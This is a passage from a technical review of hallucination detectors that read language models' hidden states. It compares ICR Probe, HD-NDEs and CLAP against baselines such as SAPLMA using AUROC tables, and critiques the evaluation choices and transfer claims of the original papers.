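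ICR Probe does better on the 3B and 14B versions of Qwen2.5, where it beats SAPLMA on all four datasets, by an average of 3.8 and 3.9 points respectively. On TriviaQA, its score rises with model size, from 0.763 at 3B to 0.768 at 7B and 0.785 at 14B, while SAPLMA's rises from 0.752 to 0.823 and then falls to 0.776. SAPLMA's large win on the 7B model may therefore be partly due to an unusually good run or choice of layer, but the same instability also makes its losses elsewhere less reliable evidence.

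### What attention and the different layers contribute

The ICR Score combines the projections and the attention scores. To separate their effects, Zhang and colleagues replaced the attention scores with a uniform distribution, so that the score only measured how unevenly the projections were spread over the context tokens. On Gemma-2, the average AUROC over the four datasets fell from 0.825 to 0.783. The probe therefore keeps most of its ability to detect errors without comparing the update to the attention, even though that comparison is supposed to distinguish the attention block from the feed-forward block.

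The probe still needs attention to outperform SAPLMA. Without attention, its average on Gemma-2 is almost equal to SAPLMA's 0.781, and SAPLMA scores higher on every dataset except SQuAD. The study did not test a version that uses attention alone. Such a test would be worthwhile because Wang, Liu and colleagues found that attention is more dispersed in hallucinated outputs, so a simple measure of dispersion might account for some of the gain.

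A second set of tests removed a third of Gemma-2's layers at a time:

| Layers removed | HaluEval | SQuAD | HotpotQA | TriviaQA | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.844 | 0.814 | 0.841 | 0.800 | |
| Early (0–13) | 0.783 | 0.805 | 0.813 | 0.789 | 0.027 |
| Middle (15–28) | 0.777 | 0.758 | 0.742 | 0.720 | 0.075 |
| Deep (29–41) | 0.729 | 0.792 | 0.794 | 0.766 | 0.055 |

Zhang and colleagues emphasise the middle layers, which matter most on three datasets. On HaluEval, though, removing the deep layers lowers the probe's score by 11.5 points, compared with 6.6 for the middle layers. Removing any one group of layers makes the probe worse on every dataset.

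This kind of test, which was missing for Factoscope, shows that ICR Probe benefits from reading the whole layer trajectory. Comparing one layer with all of them supports the same conclusion. For Qwen2.5 on HaluEval, AUROC rises from 0.769 with the best layer's score to 0.800 with the full probe, although the full probe also uses a trained network, which may account for some of the gain.

ICR Probe needs many layers because it reduces each one to a single number, discarding nearly everything the layer contains. This doesn't show that detectors in general need every layer. A hidden state from one well-chosen layer has thousands of numbers and may already include the information that ICR Probe collects from 42 layers. Researchers could test this by giving a single-layer probe the ICR Scores as extra inputs and checking whether it improves.

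### Transfer to other datasets

Zhang and colleagues also trained each detector on one dataset and tested it on the other three. On Gemma-2, switching to an unfamiliar dataset lowered AUROC by an average of 8.61% for ICR Probe, 10.18% for SAPLMA and 11.67% for SEP. They report that ICR Probe's AUROC never fell below 0.66, which they attribute to layer-wise patterns in the model that don't depend on the dataset.

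The minimum of 0.66 holds only for Gemma-2. On Qwen2.5, a probe trained on HotpotQA scored 0.639 on TriviaQA. The results for Llama-3 were lower still:

| Trained on | HaluEval | SQuAD | HotpotQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.760 | 0.721 | 0.755 | 0.629 |
| SQuAD | 0.734 | 0.763 | 0.729 | 0.566 |
| HotpotQA | 0.778 | 0.735 | 0.798 | 0.593 |
| TriviaQA | 0.697 | 0.613 | 0.675 | 0.733 |

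Two of these values do not exceed 0.6, contrary to the appendix's statement that all the results do. The average AUROC over the twelve transfers is 0.685 on Llama-3, compared with 0.764 for probes tested on the dataset they were trained on. For Qwen2.5, the figures are 0.714 and 0.777.

Most of the drop in transfer performance comes from TriviaQA. On Llama-3, the probes trained on the other three datasets average 0.596 on it. Among those three, transfer lowers scores by about three points on average, and the probe trained on HotpotQA does better on HaluEval than the probe trained on HaluEval itself. That is not very surprising, because the question-answering part of HaluEval takes its questions from HotpotQA, so the two tasks differ little. The supposedly dataset-independent patterns transfer poorly to TriviaQA, the most distinct of the four datasets.

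ICR Probe's smaller loss on Gemma-2 suggests that it transfers slightly better than SAPLMA, but the difference is about 1.6 percentage points, on one model, between datasets that all contain short-answer questions.

### Single tokens and common words

The probe averages over an answer, so it doesn't show which word is wrong. To see what it responds to, Zhang and colleagues applied it to individual tokens and published three examples. In a false answer that ended in "The Vietnam War draft.", the probe gave "Vietnam" a 0.19 probability of being correct and "draft" 0.17, but gave "The" 0.98 and the full stop 0.99. In a correct answer, "The Cree.", it gave "Cree" 0.55 and a blank space after the full stop 0.06.

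The paper concludes that the probe works on the key tokens of an answer and is unreliable on common words and punctuation. Its remaining example fits this less well. A question asked for the size of a business district in Manila, and the model answered "18.5 hectares" when the correct answer was 100 hectares. The probe gave "hectares" a probability of 0.04, which the paper counts as a success. But the unit was right, and the probe gave a probability of 0.99 to the digit "8", which was part of the wrong number. The probe may have detected an error without locating it, or the low value may have nothing to do with the error, and three examples are too few to tell which.

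The test is also somewhat unfair because the probe was trained on averages, never on the scores of a single token. The results still point to a weakness of averaging. If only a few tokens contain the evidence, every additional "the" or comma dilutes it. Three informative tokens make up 43% of the average in a seven-token answer but only 3% in a 100-token answer. The four datasets mostly call for short answers, so the published AUROC values are little help in predicting how well the probe would work on a paragraph.

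### Lower scores in other researchers' experiments

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on the same generated answers, which GPT-4o-mini had labelled. ICR Probe did far worse than in its original paper. On four Llama and Qwen models, its average AUROC over eight question-answering datasets was between 0.58 and 0.61, while SAPLMA's was between 0.74 and 0.81. The comparison also covered seven other kinds of task, such as summarisation, mathematics and code, and ICR Probe beat SAPLMA in two of the 32 combinations of task and model.

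New datasets can't explain the whole drop, because the eight include versions of the four that Zhang and colleagues used. The probe averaged 0.76 on those four with Llama-3-8B, while Li and colleagues found an average of 0.61 across all eight with Llama-3.1-8B. If the probe had still averaged 0.76 on the original four, its average on the other four would have to be about 0.45, which is worse than guessing. It must therefore have scored lower on the original datasets too.

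One difference is that Li and colleagues' classifier has hidden layers of 256 and 128 units, one layer fewer than the original. By Zhang and colleagues' measurements, that should lower the score by about one point, but ICR Probe trails SAPLMA by an average of 18 points on question answering. Another difference is that *OpenHalDet* by default averages hidden states over all the answer tokens for detectors that read them. This probably helps SAPLMA, which then uses the whole answer as ICR Probe does. That might explain a higher score for SAPLMA but not a lower one for ICR Probe. The other possible causes are the labels, the prompts and the details of the score, including the choice of norm and the handling of the top k tokens. To find out which of these matters, someone would have to run the original code on Li and colleagues' answers. Until then, only the original experiments support ICR Probe's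 2.5-point advantage over SAPLMA. ICR Probe also scored 0.578, close to guessing, when *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* tested it on paired examples.

Low scores reported for "ICR Probe" come from more than one method. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses the name for a baseline that measures the cosine similarity, or drift, between the hidden states of adjacent reasoning steps. The ICR Score instead measures updates from one layer to the next and compares them with attention, so results for one detector are not evidence about the other.

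## HD-NDEs: neural differential equations over the token sequence

HD-NDEs, a family of three detectors from 2025, takes one hidden state per token, usually from the last layer, and treats the token's position in the text as time. It therefore keeps the order of the tokens, which ICR Probe loses by averaging its scores over an answer's tokens, but it discards nearly all the layers. Descriptions of HD-NDEs often wrongly present it as a model of layer dynamics, and the phrase "the full dynamics of LLMs" in the abstract of *HD-NDEs* can be read that way.

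Its results therefore bear on whether the path to a final hidden state contains evidence of an error that the final state lacks, not on whether reading every layer helps.

### Errors in the middle of a sentence

The researchers argue that a last-token probe often misses an error at the beginning or in the middle of a statement. Their example is the pair of answers that differ in the middle and end in the same words. To plot the two answers, they reduced each token's hidden state to a single number with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The values for the two answers are identical up to the first word that differs, then separate, and nearly meet again at the end.

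The identical start is unavoidable, because a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it. The near-identical end is weaker evidence than it looks, because attention can carry information about the error forward to the last token, and a plot of one direction would miss that information if it lay in any of the thousands of others. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, the direction separating the average correct answer from the average false one accounted for less than 3% of the variance in the hidden states, so PCA's leading direction could easily miss it.

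A better test of the argument is how well last-token probes do on sentences that differ by only a word or two. The researchers built a dataset of such sentences, and the probes do badly on it.

### Three kinds of differential equation

HD-NDEs first uses PCA to shrink each hidden state to 1,024 numbers, from 4,096 in a 7-billion-parameter Llama model or 5,120 in a 13-billion-parameter one. This gives a sequence y = (y₀, y₁, …, yₙ) with one vector per token. A small network h turns y into a starting state z(0).

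A differential equation then describes how z changes over time. In a neural differential equation, a trained network f supplies the rate of change. The three variants are a neural ordinary differential equation (ODE), a neural controlled differential equation (CDE) and a neural stochastic differential equation (SDE):

ODE: z(t) = z(0) + ∫₀ᵗ f(s, z(s)) ds

CDE: z(t) = z(0) + ∫₀ᵗ f(s, z(s)) dY(s)

SDE: z(t) = z(0) + ∫₀ᵗ f(s, z(s)) ds + ∫₀ᵗ g(s, z(s)) dW(s)

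In the CDE, the control path Y is a smooth curve through the token vectors y₀ to yₙ. In the SDE, W is Brownian motion, a continuous random walk, and a second network g sets how strongly W disturbs z.

A numerical solver approximates the integrals step by step. The simplest solver, Euler's method, adds the current rate of change at each step:

z(t+1) = z(t) + f(t, z(t))

Euler's method accumulates errors over a long text, so HD-NDEs solves the ODE with a fourth-order Runge-Kutta method, which evaluates f four times per step and takes a weighted average of the results. For the SDE, it uses Euler's method with a random term added at each step. It then combines the states from all the steps into one vector, and a linear classifier turns this vector into the probability of a hallucination.

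The researchers train the networks with the adjoint method, which solves another differential equation backwards in time to find how the classification error depends on z(t). This avoids storing every intermediate step of the solver. Training takes about twice as long as for SAPLMA. The printed formula for the parameter gradient contains the derivative of f with respect to z, but it should contain the derivative with respect to the parameters. This is probably a misprint, but implementing the formula as written would give the wrong gradient.

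### Which variants follow the text

A toy example shows how a CDE can use the order of events. Suppose each token vector is a single number, z(0) is 0 and f = 1 + t. One answer has the control path (0, 1, 1) and another has (0, 0, 1). Both paths end at 1, so a probe that reads only the last value can't tell them apart. In a CDE, Euler's method multiplies f by the change in the path at each step:

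First answer: z = 1 · (1 − 0) + 2 · (1 − 1) = 1

Second answer: z = 1 · (0 − 0) + 2 · (1 − 0) = 2

The results differ because f gives a change in the second step twice the weight of a change in the first. If f were always 1, both answers would end at z = 1 and the CDE would lose the difference too. Training has to find an f that preserves the useful differences in the final z.

An ODE with the same f and the same starting state gives z = 1 + 2 = 3 for both answers, because the path doesn't appear in its equation. The SDE adds noise, but the noise contains no information about the text. Only the CDE therefore receives new information from the tokens after the start, while the ODE and SDE depend entirely on what h puts into z(0) for information about the text.

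The published definition is unclear about how much of the text h takes as input. The equations pass it the whole sequence y, but the formal description of h specifies a single 1,024-number vector. The reported scores rule out the possibility that h uses only the first token. In the question-answering tests, that token belongs to the question, so its hidden state is the same whichever answer follows. A detector limited to that token could do no better than chance at telling the two answers apart, but the ODE scored an AUROC of at least 0.805 with every model on every question-answering dataset.

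So h must take its input from later in the text, perhaps from the last token or a summary of all the tokens. The ODE then applies a long series of computations to this fixed input, much as a deeper version of SAPLMA would, rather than processing the answer token by token. The SDE does the same with added noise. Processing the tokens in sequence therefore cannot explain any advantage these two variants have over a last-token probe.

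### Edited statements and question-answer pairs

The first group of tests uses statements from Azaria and Mitchell's true-false dataset. The HD-NDEs researchers asked GPT-4o to write versions with the opposite truth value by changing only a few words. They selected 550 statements about companies, 560 about scientific facts, 500 about cities and 500 about inventions. In their example, "The earth orbits the sun" becomes "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", which changes the middle of the sentence but keeps the last words the same.

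The second group uses TruthfulQA, TriviaQA, HaluEval and Natural Questions (NQ), with 1,000 samples from each. For this group, the researchers instead chose the correct and incorrect answers that differed most in wording, as measured by Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other. Both groups consist of paired examples, not generated answers.

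One of the baselines, Probe@Exact, takes its name from the exact answer tokens that Orgad and colleagues used, such as "Hartford" in "The capital is Hartford". It applies logistic regression to the hidden state at such a token. SAPLMA and MIND serve as the other trained baselines, and all three read the last layer in the main tests. Averaged over six language models, the AUROC values were:

| Dataset | SAPLMA | MIND | Probe@Exact | ODE | CDE | SDE |
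|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 0.613 | 0.625 | 0.622 | 0.668 | 0.724 | 0.732 |
| Facts | 0.611 | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.649 | 0.733 | 0.734 |
| Cities | 0.635 | 0.654 | 0.653 | 0.745 | 0.772 | 0.803 |
| Inventions | 0.613 | 0.622 | 0.618 | 0.752 | 0.807 | 0.770 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.857 | 0.863 | 0.861 | 0.845 | 0.860 | 0.876 |
| TriviaQA | 0.823 | 0.819 | 0.829 | 0.833 | 0.844 | 0.831 |
| HaluEval | 0.899 | 0.920 | 0.923 | 0.921 | 0.954 | 0.941 |
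| NQ | 0.899 | 0.907 | 0.913 | 0.910 | 0.928 | 0.921 |

The paper reports an average gain of over 14 points on the edited statements, which matches the leads of the CDE (14.1 points) and the SDE (14.2 points) over SAPLMA. Their lead over MIND, the best of the three baselines on these data, is about 12.6 points. The ODE beats SAPLMA by only 8.5 points. The largest single gain over SAPLMA is 24.3 points, for the CDE on Inventions with Gemma-2-9B. In the same test, the CDE beats MIND by 25.1 points and Probe@Exact by 26.4.

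The individual scores are imprecise. The paper describes a split for SAPLMA that uses three quarters of the data for training, which would leave about 125 test statements for a topic with 500. The standard error of one AUROC value is then roughly four to five points. An average lead of 14 points over four topics is still far too large to be due to chance.

On the question-answer pairs, the lead nearly disappears. The CDE averages 0.896, the SDE 0.892 and the ODE 0.877, compared with 0.882 for Probe@Exact and 0.870 for SAPLMA. The paper describes the differences as less than 6%, which is true of the average on each dataset but not of every model. On HaluEval with Alpaca-13B, the SDE beats SAPLMA by 7.6 points. On TruthfulQA, SAPLMA beats both the ODE and the CDE with two of the six models.

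To explain the contrast, the researchers plotted the last token's hidden states in two dimensions. True and false edited statements overlapped heavily, while correct and incorrect TruthfulQA answers formed much clearer groups. They argue that a last-token probe already does well when answers differ greatly in wording, and that information from earlier tokens helps only when the differences are subtle.

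The results fit this account and also show how easy the question-answer pairs are. EUBHD, a method that measures the model's uncertainty about key tokens, scored between 0.774 and 0.817 on TruthfulQA and TriviaQA but never above 0.611 on the edited statements. Levenshtein distance also favours pairs in which one answer is much longer than the other, so a detector might score better by using length alone.

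### What could explain the gain on edited statements

The edits may have introduced a cue to the label. If GPT-4o made many of the false statements by adding "not" or "doesn't" to true ones, a detector could use the negation to predict the label without any sign of whether the language model knows the fact. The CDE receives the hidden state of the word "doesn't" directly, whereas a last-token probe receives only the information about that word that attention has carried to the last token. Negation would not predict the label if GPT-4o made equally many true statements by negating false ones. *HD-NDEs* doesn't report how many edits of either kind there were.

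The experiments do not include a classifier trained only on the words of the statements, which would show how much can be predicted from the wording alone. If that classifier scored near 0.5, the cue could not explain the gain.

The baselines may also be weaker than necessary. For the edited statements, the researchers applied Probe@Exact to "key tokens" but didn't say how they chose them. The choice matters because a token that precedes the edit has the same hidden state in both versions. In the example about the earth, a probe at "earth" could not distinguish the true statement from the false one, while a probe at "sun" might.

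The version of SAPLMA in these tests is larger than the original, with hidden layers of 1,024, 512 and 256 units. For a 13-billion-parameter Llama model, it has about 5.9 million weights and is trained on roughly 400 statements per topic, which raises the risk of overfitting. But Probe@Exact is only a logistic regression and does hardly better, so the size of SAPLMA's network can't fully explain its weak results.

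Comparing the variants gives a rough idea of how much the token path contributes. The CDE, which follows the path, beats the ODE, which does not, by 5.6 points on the edited statements and 1.9 on the question-answer pairs. Even this comparison doesn't isolate the path's effect, because the CDE's f has eight network layers and the ODE's has ten, with a different activation function.

The SDE is harder to reconcile with the researchers' explanation. It averages 0.760 on the edited statements, almost the same as the CDE's 0.759, although it receives no text after the start. The researchers suggest that the CDE and SDE capture "richer dynamical behaviors" than the ODE. The SDE may instead do better because random disturbances during training make the network less likely to memorise a small dataset, as dropout does in ordinary networks. Its advantage over the ODE would then come from better training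 and have little to do with the path of an answer.

A more informative baseline would read the same 1,024-number vectors at every token without a differential equation. The simplest would average them. A GRU, the recurrent network that Factoscope uses for its ranks, would take their order into account. If the GRU matched the CDE, the gain would come from reading every token rather than from the equation. The researchers cite studies in which neural differential equations outperformed recurrent networks on other kinds of sequences, but they did not compare the two on hallucination detection.

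*Low-Cost Black-Box Detection of LLM Hallucinations via Dynamical System Prediction* (2026) describes a detector that models the token sequence using Koopman models instead of a neural differential equation. Koopman models represent a complicated system by linear dynamics in a transformed space. The detector fits one model to correct answers and another to hallucinated ones. A separate model embeds the output text, and the detector takes these embeddings as input, so it can run on language models whose hidden states are inaccessible.

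### Moving the detector to another layer

The main results use the last layer, which is often a poor choice for a single-layer probe. To check whether this distorted the comparison, the researchers moved all the detectors to other layers of Vicuna-13B and tested them on the statements about companies:

| Layer | SAPLMA | MIND | Probe@Exact | ODE | CDE | SDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.694 | 0.700 | 0.667 | 0.723 | 0.800 | 0.736 |
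| 20 | 0.705 | 0.703 | 0.691 | 0.739 | 0.817 | 0.738 |
| 24 | 0.710 | 0.713 | 0.688 | 0.740 | 0.802 | 0.724 |
| 28 | 0.681 | 0.689 | 0.675 | 0.724 | 0.789 | 0.740 |
| Last | 0.682 | 0.698 | 0.672 | 0.729 | 0.798 | 0.723 |

Every detector does better at some middle layer than at the last one, but by at most 2.8 points. The CDE leads SAPLMA by 11.6 points at the last layer and by 10.7 when each uses its best layer, so a poor choice of layer explains little of the CDE's advantage. The SDE's lead over SAPLMA on this model and topic is smaller, at 4.1 points at the last layer and 3.0 at their best layers.

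These tests change which layer the detector reads but never combine layers. A CDE could in principle take the states of several layers at each token, and comparing that version with the standard one would measure what the extra layers add.

The researchers used the same model and topic, along with TruthfulQA, to choose the number of PCA dimensions and the depth of f. Performance rose with the number of dimensions up to 1,024, the highest setting they adopted. It also rose with depth, but more slowly beyond eight layers for the CDE and ten for the other variants. Because these datasets are also part of the main results, their scores may be slightly inflated. The largest gains, however, are on Cities and Inventions.

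### Transfer to an unfamiliar topic

For a test of transfer, the researchers trained the detectors on statements about companies, scientific facts and cities, then tested them on inventions, again with Vicuna-13B. They conclude that HD-NDEs loses less than SAPLMA, MIND and Probe@Exact when the topic is new. Setting the results beside the scores of detectors trained on inventions gives a different picture:

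| Detector | Trained on Inventions | Trained on the other topics | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 0.693 | 0.654 | 0.039 |
| MIND | 0.712 | 0.676 | 0.036 |
| Probe@Exact | 0.702 | 0.694 | 0.008 |
| ODE | 0.804 | 0.796 | 0.008 |
| CDE | 0.812 | 0.801 | 0.011 |
| SDE | 0.859 | 0.843 | 0.016 |

Probe@Exact's score falls as little as the ODE's and less than the CDE's or SDE's, so the claim of a smaller decline holds only against SAPLMA and MIND. Even that evidence is weak, because if the scores in the first column come from about 125 test statements, their standard errors are as large as the biggest loss in the table.

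The two columns also differ in the amount of training data. The three other topics have 1,610 statements in total, about four times as many as three quarters of the Inventions set. A detector could lose accuracy because the topic is new and regain most of it from the larger training set. Training on the same number of statements in both cases would separate the two effects.

The test better supports a simpler conclusion, that HD-NDEs keeps its lead on a new topic of this kind. Its three variants score 10 to 15 points higher than Probe@Exact, the best transferred baseline. This lead is close to the one they have over the best baseline when trained on inventions.

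But moving to inventions is a small change, because all four topics consist of short statements from the same collection, with edits by the same language model under the same instruction. A cue such as an added "doesn't" would work almost as well on a new topic, so a small loss doesn't show that the detectors found a general sign of falsehood. Orgad and colleagues' probes transferred well mainly between tasks that require similar skills. *HD-NDEs* reports no tests of transfer from the edited statements to the question-answering datasets, or between any two of those datasets, where ICR Probe had its largest losses.

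Such a change may be a particular problem for the CDE, because the control path drives its state at every step. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026), which applies a neural CDE to the successive steps of AI agents, warns that the path can carry misleading signals when the input differs from the training data. Its method adds a gate, a small network that can weaken each component of the path's influence. HD-NDEs has no such gate. The near-constant score on inventions doesn't show that it can do without one, because those statements closely resemble the training data.

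### Differential equations over layers

The theory behind HD-NDEs applies more naturally to layers than to tokens. The researchers cite work that interprets a transformer as a numerical solver for a differential equation, with layer number as time. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) explains that this interpretation comes from the residual stream. Each layer adds an update to the hidden state it receives, just as each step of Euler's method adds a rate of change to the current value.

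Successive tokens at one layer have no such relation. The hidden state of "sun" starts from the vector for "sun", not from the hidden state of "the", and takes in information from earlier tokens through attention. The solver analogy therefore gives no reason to expect a differential equation to fit a token trajectory especially well. A CDE can still be a good sequence classifier, which is what its inventors designed it to be, but its results have to justify using it here.

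Several researchers have used differential equations over a model's layers to build language models. In *Neural ODE Transformers*, the attention and feed-forward weights vary as functions of a continuous layer number, and the resulting models perform about as well as ordinary transformers or better. *Continuous-Depth Transformers with Learned Control Dynamics* (2026) also builds a neural ODE over depth into a model's architecture. Neither paper proposes a hallucination detector.

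Some detectors use terms from dynamical systems and directly measure how hidden states change across layers. *The Geometry of Truth* (2025) maps hidden states from different layers into a common space with sentence embeddings, then calculates the "velocity" and "acceleration" of the path and how far it converges. Damirchi and colleagues' *Truth as a Trajectory* (2026) uses the displacement from one layer to the next, aiming for a signal that transfers between datasets. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* builds on that work but argues that displacement alone does not fully determine the computation, so it also uses the location of the hidden states at selected depths.

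*Lyapunov Probes for Hallucination Detection in Large Foundation Models* (2026) draws on stability theory, which studies whether a system returns to its state after a disturbance. The paper treats factual knowledge as stable points in the space of hidden states, with hallucinations expected near the borders between stable and unstable regions. It trains small probes with constraints on their derivatives so that the probes' confidence decays steadily. This method applies an idea from the mathematics of dynamics to the probe itself rather than fitting an equation to a layer trajectory.

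NODE-Probe comes closer because it treats the layers as time steps in a model inspired by neural ODEs. However, *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* includes it only to test whether complex designs help. In that paper, NODE-Probe had an AUROC of 0.890, compared with 0.952 for a linear probe at a single layer.

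## CLAP: an attention network over the activations of all layers

Cross-Layer Attention Probing (CLAP) classifies an answer from one token's hidden states at every layer, whereas HD-NDEs uses many tokens at one layer. Malavika Suresh and colleagues presented CLAP at a workshop on trustworthy AI in October 2025. Factoscope and ICR Probe first compute hand-designed features from the layers, such as ranks or ICR Scores, while CLAP learns how to combine the hidden states directly. *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* is based on the hypothesis that the most useful layers differ from task to task.

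### From a stack of layers to one score

CLAP takes the hidden state x(l) of the answer's last token at each layer l. A learned matrix P, the same for all layers, shrinks each hidden state to 128 numbers, from 4,096 in Llama-7B:

h(l) = P · x(l)

CLAP arranges the shrunken vectors in a sequence, one per layer, like the words of a sentence in a language model. It adds one more vector at the front, the summary token c, whose initial values are learned and are the same for every answer. One or two transformer encoder layers process the sequence, and a linear classifier turns the summary token's output vector into a probability of hallucination.

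Inside an encoder layer, attention lets the summary token collect information from the language model's layers. With one attention head, and leaving out the summary token's attention to itself, the step is

c′ = Σ α(l) · V · h(l), where α(l) = softmax((Q · c) · (K · h(l)) / √128)

Q, K and V are learned matrices, and the softmax runs over the layers. The weight α(l) depends on the hidden state at layer l, so it can differ between answers. If three layers get the scores 2, 1 and 0 before the softmax, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Another answer might get the scores 0, 1 and 2, which reverses the weights. A linear classifier on the concatenated hidden states of all layers would apply the same weights to both answers.

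In the first encoder layer, the vectors for different language-model layers also exchange information with each other, but the summary token can use the results only if there is a second encoder layer.

Attention ignores the order of its inputs, so transformers usually add a vector to each input that marks its position. The paper says that the inputs follow the order of the layers but doesn't mention position vectors. Without them, CLAP would give the same result if the layers were shuffled, though it could still learn to recognise some layers by the typical values of their hidden states.

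### Results on one answer per question

Suresh and colleagues tested CLAP on answers that five language models generated without access to any source text. The questions came from TriviaQA, Natural Questions and StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions require several steps of reasoning. For the first two, they labelled an answer by how many words it shared with the reference answer. They counted refusals as hallucinations.

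Greedy answers are those a model produces by always choosing its most probable next token. With one greedy answer per question in both training and test data, the AUROC values, averaged over the datasets, were:

| Model | Output entropy | Best attention head | Last layer, linear | Last layer, nonlinear | CLAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 0.690 | 0.640 | 0.777 | 0.772 | 0.781 |
| Alpaca-7B | 0.786 | 0.812 | 0.852 | 0.858 | 0.866 |
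| Vicuna-7B | 0.804 | 0.780 | 0.884 | 0.882 | 0.885 |
| Gemma-2B | 0.628 | 0.735 | 0.702 | 0.712 | 0.727 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.697 | 0.666 | 0.661 | 0.665 | 0.681 |

CLAP beats the linear probe on every model, by 0.1 to 2.5 points and by about 1.3 on average. It beats the nonlinear probe, which follows SAPLMA's design, by an average of 1.0 point. On Gemma-2B it loses to a linear probe on a single attention head, and on Llama-3.1-8B it loses to output entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty computed without hidden states.

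The averages hide some variation between datasets. On TriviaQA, CLAP ties with the linear probe for Llama-7B and loses to it by 0.3 points for Alpaca and 0.7 for Vicuna, but wins by about three points for Gemma-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. The largest gain, 4.1 points, is on StrategyQA with Alpaca. That dataset has only 458 test questions, so each AUROC has a standard error of about two points. With Llama-3.1-8B, both CLAP and the linear probe are at chance on StrategyQA, which lowers their averages. The averages for this model cover only two datasets because the researchers excluded Natural Questions, where it got more than 95% of the questions wrong.

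A bigger problem is that the main baselines use only the last layer. On Llama-2-7b, SAPLMA was 12 points less accurate at that layer than at its best layer. A probe on the best layer's hidden states could therefore eliminate CLAP's gain of 1.3 points, but the main tests don't include such a probe.

An extra experiment on Gemma-2B compared CLAP with a probe from *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* The probe takes a learned weighted average over up to 20 tokens at a single position in the network, chosen because it scored highest on validation data. When both detectors were trained on 2,000 TriviaQA answers, the probe scored 0.777 and CLAP scored 0.763. On data like the training data, reading more tokens at one well-chosen position helped slightly more than reading more layers at one token.

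### Several answers to the same question

A detector trained on one answer per question may only learn which kinds of question the model often gets wrong, which doesn't help it choose between two answers to the same question. Factoscope could also have learned this shortcut.

To address this, Suresh and colleagues had the models write eight or ten more answers to each question, choosing tokens at random according to their probabilities. They labelled each answer separately and added them all to the training data. Some questions then had both correct and false answers, so a detector could only fit both labels by using differences between the answers. They also put all answers to one question in the same training batch, the group of examples that the network uses for one update.

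The next table gives AUROC on the sampled answers. The last three columns are for detectors that had sampled answers in their training data:

| Model | Linear, greedy only | CLAP, greedy only | Linear | Nonlinear | CLAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 0.758 | 0.743 | 0.888 | 0.890 | 0.899 |
| Alpaca-7B | 0.848 | 0.848 | 0.860 | 0.868 | 0.881 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.908 | 0.911 | 0.931 | 0.933 | 0.933 |
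| Gemma-2B | 0.654 | 0.697 | 0.734 | 0.745 | 0.765 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.683 | 0.696 | 0.735 | 0.741 | 0.749 |

Adding sampled answers to the training data raises CLAP's average by 6.6 points and the linear probe's by 5.9. With the extra data, CLAP leads the linear probe by 1.6 points, so the gain from adding data is about four times the gain from using CLAP instead of the linear probe. Without the extra data, CLAP does worse on Llama-7B's sampled answers than every other method, including output entropy, which scores 0.843. On Gemma-2B, the attention-head probe again has the highest score, 0.768, by a small margin.

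Batching has a surprisingly large effect. When the researchers spread the answers over random batches instead, the linear probe's average fell from 0.830 to 0.767, about the same as without any sampled answers. For Vicuna on TriviaQA, it fell from 0.954 to 0.770. A linear probe's training loss has no separate local minima, so the order of the examples should make little difference once training has converged. The gap suggests training with random batches stopped too early, or the two set-ups differed in some other way.

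It is also unclear how well these scores measure the ability to tell correct answers from false ones to the same question. The paper gives one AUROC per dataset and doesn't describe calculating it question by question. Suppose a model gives nine correct answers and one false answer to an easy question, and one correct answer and nine false ones to a hard question. A detector that gives all answers to the hard question one high risk score, and all answers to the easy question one low score, has an AUROC of 0.90 across the 20 answers, even though it can't distinguish between any two answers to the same question. Calculating AUROC within each question and then averaging would remove this effect.

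Suresh and colleagues also used CLAP to decide when to replace an answer. If CLAP flags the greedy answer, the model writes another with DoLa, a method that adjusts the output probabilities by contrasting the last layer with earlier ones. If CLAP flags that answer too, the system abstains. Averaged over three models and two datasets, 42.1% of greedy answers were correct, and replacing only the flagged ones raised this to 53.8%. With abstention, the system declined 27.0% of questions and answered 65.7% of the rest correctly. Most of the benefit doesn't depend on CLAP, since on Llama-7B replacement gave 61.1% correct answers with CLAP and 60.2% with the linear probe.

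### Twenty transfer pairs

For the transfer tests, the researchers added three sets of questions from the database Wikidata, about the countries of cities, the birth dates of players and the casts of films. Five datasets give twenty ordered pairs of a training set and a different test set. CLAP's competitors here are linear probes, one for each layer, combined in four ways:

- the probe at the last layer
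- the probe that is most accurate on validation data from the training domain, which is a best-layer probe
- the most confident probe, chosen anew for each answer
- a majority vote of all the probes

The paper reports CLAP's advantage as a relative gain in AUROC, in per cent:

| Model | Last layer | Most accurate layer | Most confident layer | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 4.9 | 2.1 | 4.9 | 1.7 |
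| Alpaca-7B | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Vicuna-7B | 5.1 | 1.3 | −1.8 | 5.2 |
| Gemma-2B | 6.3 | 3.6 | 1.4 | 3.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.4 | −1.6 | −2.2 | 5.9 |

These figures are relative gains, so they look larger than the point differences in the earlier tables. A 2% gain on an AUROC of 0.60 is only 1.2 points. CLAP's average gain is 3.9% over the last layer but only 1.4% over the most accurate layer. On Llama-3.1-8B, the newest of the five models, both the most accurate layer and the most confident layer beat CLAP. CLAP's gains over semantic entropy probes are far larger, from 15% to 45%.

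Selecting the most confident probe is also an all-layer detection method, because it requires running every probe. It uses only logistic regression and comes within 0.7% of CLAP on average.

The paper doesn't list the AUROC values behind these averages, so a reader can't tell whether the detectors being compared are useful or both perform close to chance. It is also unclear whether the average for Llama-3.1-8B includes Natural Questions, which the main tests excluded for this model.

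### Is attention necessary?

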